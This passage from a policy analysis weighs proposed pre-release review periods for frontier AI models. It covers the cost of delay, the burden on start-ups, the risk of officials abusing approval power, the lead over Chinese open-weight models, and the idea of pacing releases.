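Delay would usually do less harm with AI than with drugs, because a customer waiting for a new model can use its predecessor, which is usually about two months older, while a patient waiting for a new drug may have no other treatment. Castro's objection applies least to Amodei's waiting period, which would not delay sales. The objection is most serious for cyberdefence, where a few weeks without the best model could matter if attackers already had something comparable.

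Large companies would cope better with any of these proposals. A company with several products can keep selling the others during a 90-day review, while a start-up with a single model would have to pay its staff and computing bills with nothing to sell. Some state rules therefore apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but start-ups dispute that this spares them the burden, according to Lawfare. Their larger customers may still ask for the same paperwork.

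A wait on internal research would probably affect incumbents more than start-ups. Anthropic's pledge covers only models that advance the frontier, so a company that was catching up could use its newest model at once while the leader held back. But the testing and auditing in Amodei's outline would cost a small developer about as much as a large one. His proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Suspicion is natural when a leading company drafts rules for its own industry, though Amodei's rules would bind Anthropic first.

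### Officials who dislike a company

A government with the power to block a model could use that power to punish a company it disliked. Anthropic has more reason than most to worry about this because it lost two models overnight in June after a dispute with officials. Amodei proposes a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Westover thinks such a process would be hard to write because there is no agreed standard for a good safety case, and a reviewer could treat two companies differently without anyone being able to prove it. Lifland and his colleagues similarly concede that the risk limit they would ideally like is less robust to "government malice and/or incompetence".

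A fixed wait leaves officials much less room for abuse. If every covered model waits 60 days from a filing date that both sides can verify, officials have no decision to delay. They would still decide which models the rule covers, when to extend the wait and who gets an emergency exception, so they would need to publish criteria and reasons for those decisions. But a fixed wait could not stop the release of a dangerous model.

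The offshore and drug regulators can refuse approval but must explain why. A similar rule for AI could require a written reason for each refusal or extension, with classified details removed, and allow a quick appeal to a court. The rule would leave evidence of favouritism, though it would not prevent it.

### Rivals abroad and downloadable models

One objection to a fixed review period is that it would give away the American lead, because an American review would not bind foreign developers, and anyone can download and run an open-weight model without asking its maker. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to reach benchmark scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A Mozilla report put China's open-weight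 models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

If rivals kept their present pace, delaying every American release by the same amount would shorten the 93-day public lead only once, by the length of the delay. A 30-day review would leave a lead of 63 days, a 60-day review would leave 33 days, and a 90-day review would leave three days. With an 18-month review, the best American models would go on sale more than a year after open-weight models of the same ability.

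A review that held up development would be worse, because it would add a delay with every generation. Under the I + T formula, a 60-day wait would set an American company back 60 days on each model, and it would lose its lead over Kimi by the second model.

These calculations probably exaggerate the danger, since rivals would not keep the same pace. Chinese developers train partly on the output of American models, and Lifland and his colleagues argue that slower American progress would leave them less to copy or steal. American developers' unreleased models would also stay ahead. Benchmark scores may overstate the ability of a model tuned for the tests. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. That is longer than Raschka's figure but still too short for an 18-month review to be workable.

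The short gap also limits what a review can achieve. Holding back a model keeps a dangerous ability from hackers only until a downloadable model has the same ability, which takes about three months on Raschka's figures. Delaying a strong hacking model for a 30-day review would be worthwhile mainly if defenders used the time to repair their systems.

For these reasons, Lifland thinks a national slowdown can't be enough. He believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to seek an agreement with China. Amodei expects more from domestic rules and relies on export controls to hold China back. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The 93 days support that view for a review of about a month, but not for one as long as the FDA's.

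### Fitting the pace to the review

Most of these objections take the release interval as given and concern whether a review can fit into it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should instead slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes pacing as choosing the speed of AI development, faster when security is good and slower when institutions can't keep up.

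Recent releases suggest that the pace can change. Until February 2026, a 90-day review would almost have fitted between Anthropic's Opus releases. Returning to that schedule would restore the pace of early 2026, when AI was widely seen as advancing. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which shows that a leading company can choose to pause releases.

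American AI developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days while its competitors didn't could lose its lead. That may be why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself but recommended 60 to 90 for everyone. A legal minimum would remove that disadvantage among American companies, but not against foreign ones.

Leicht's main complaint is that nobody has settled what pacing would mean in practice, and any limit on pace does need something measurable. Amodei's capability thresholds depend on a reliable measure of capability, and he credits OpenAI with suggesting perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Calendar time is cruder but much easier to check. A rule that each company could release one new top model every 90 days would need no measure of capability, and reviewers would know months in advance when the next model was due. Companies might respond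 by making each model a bigger advance, which would be harder to review.
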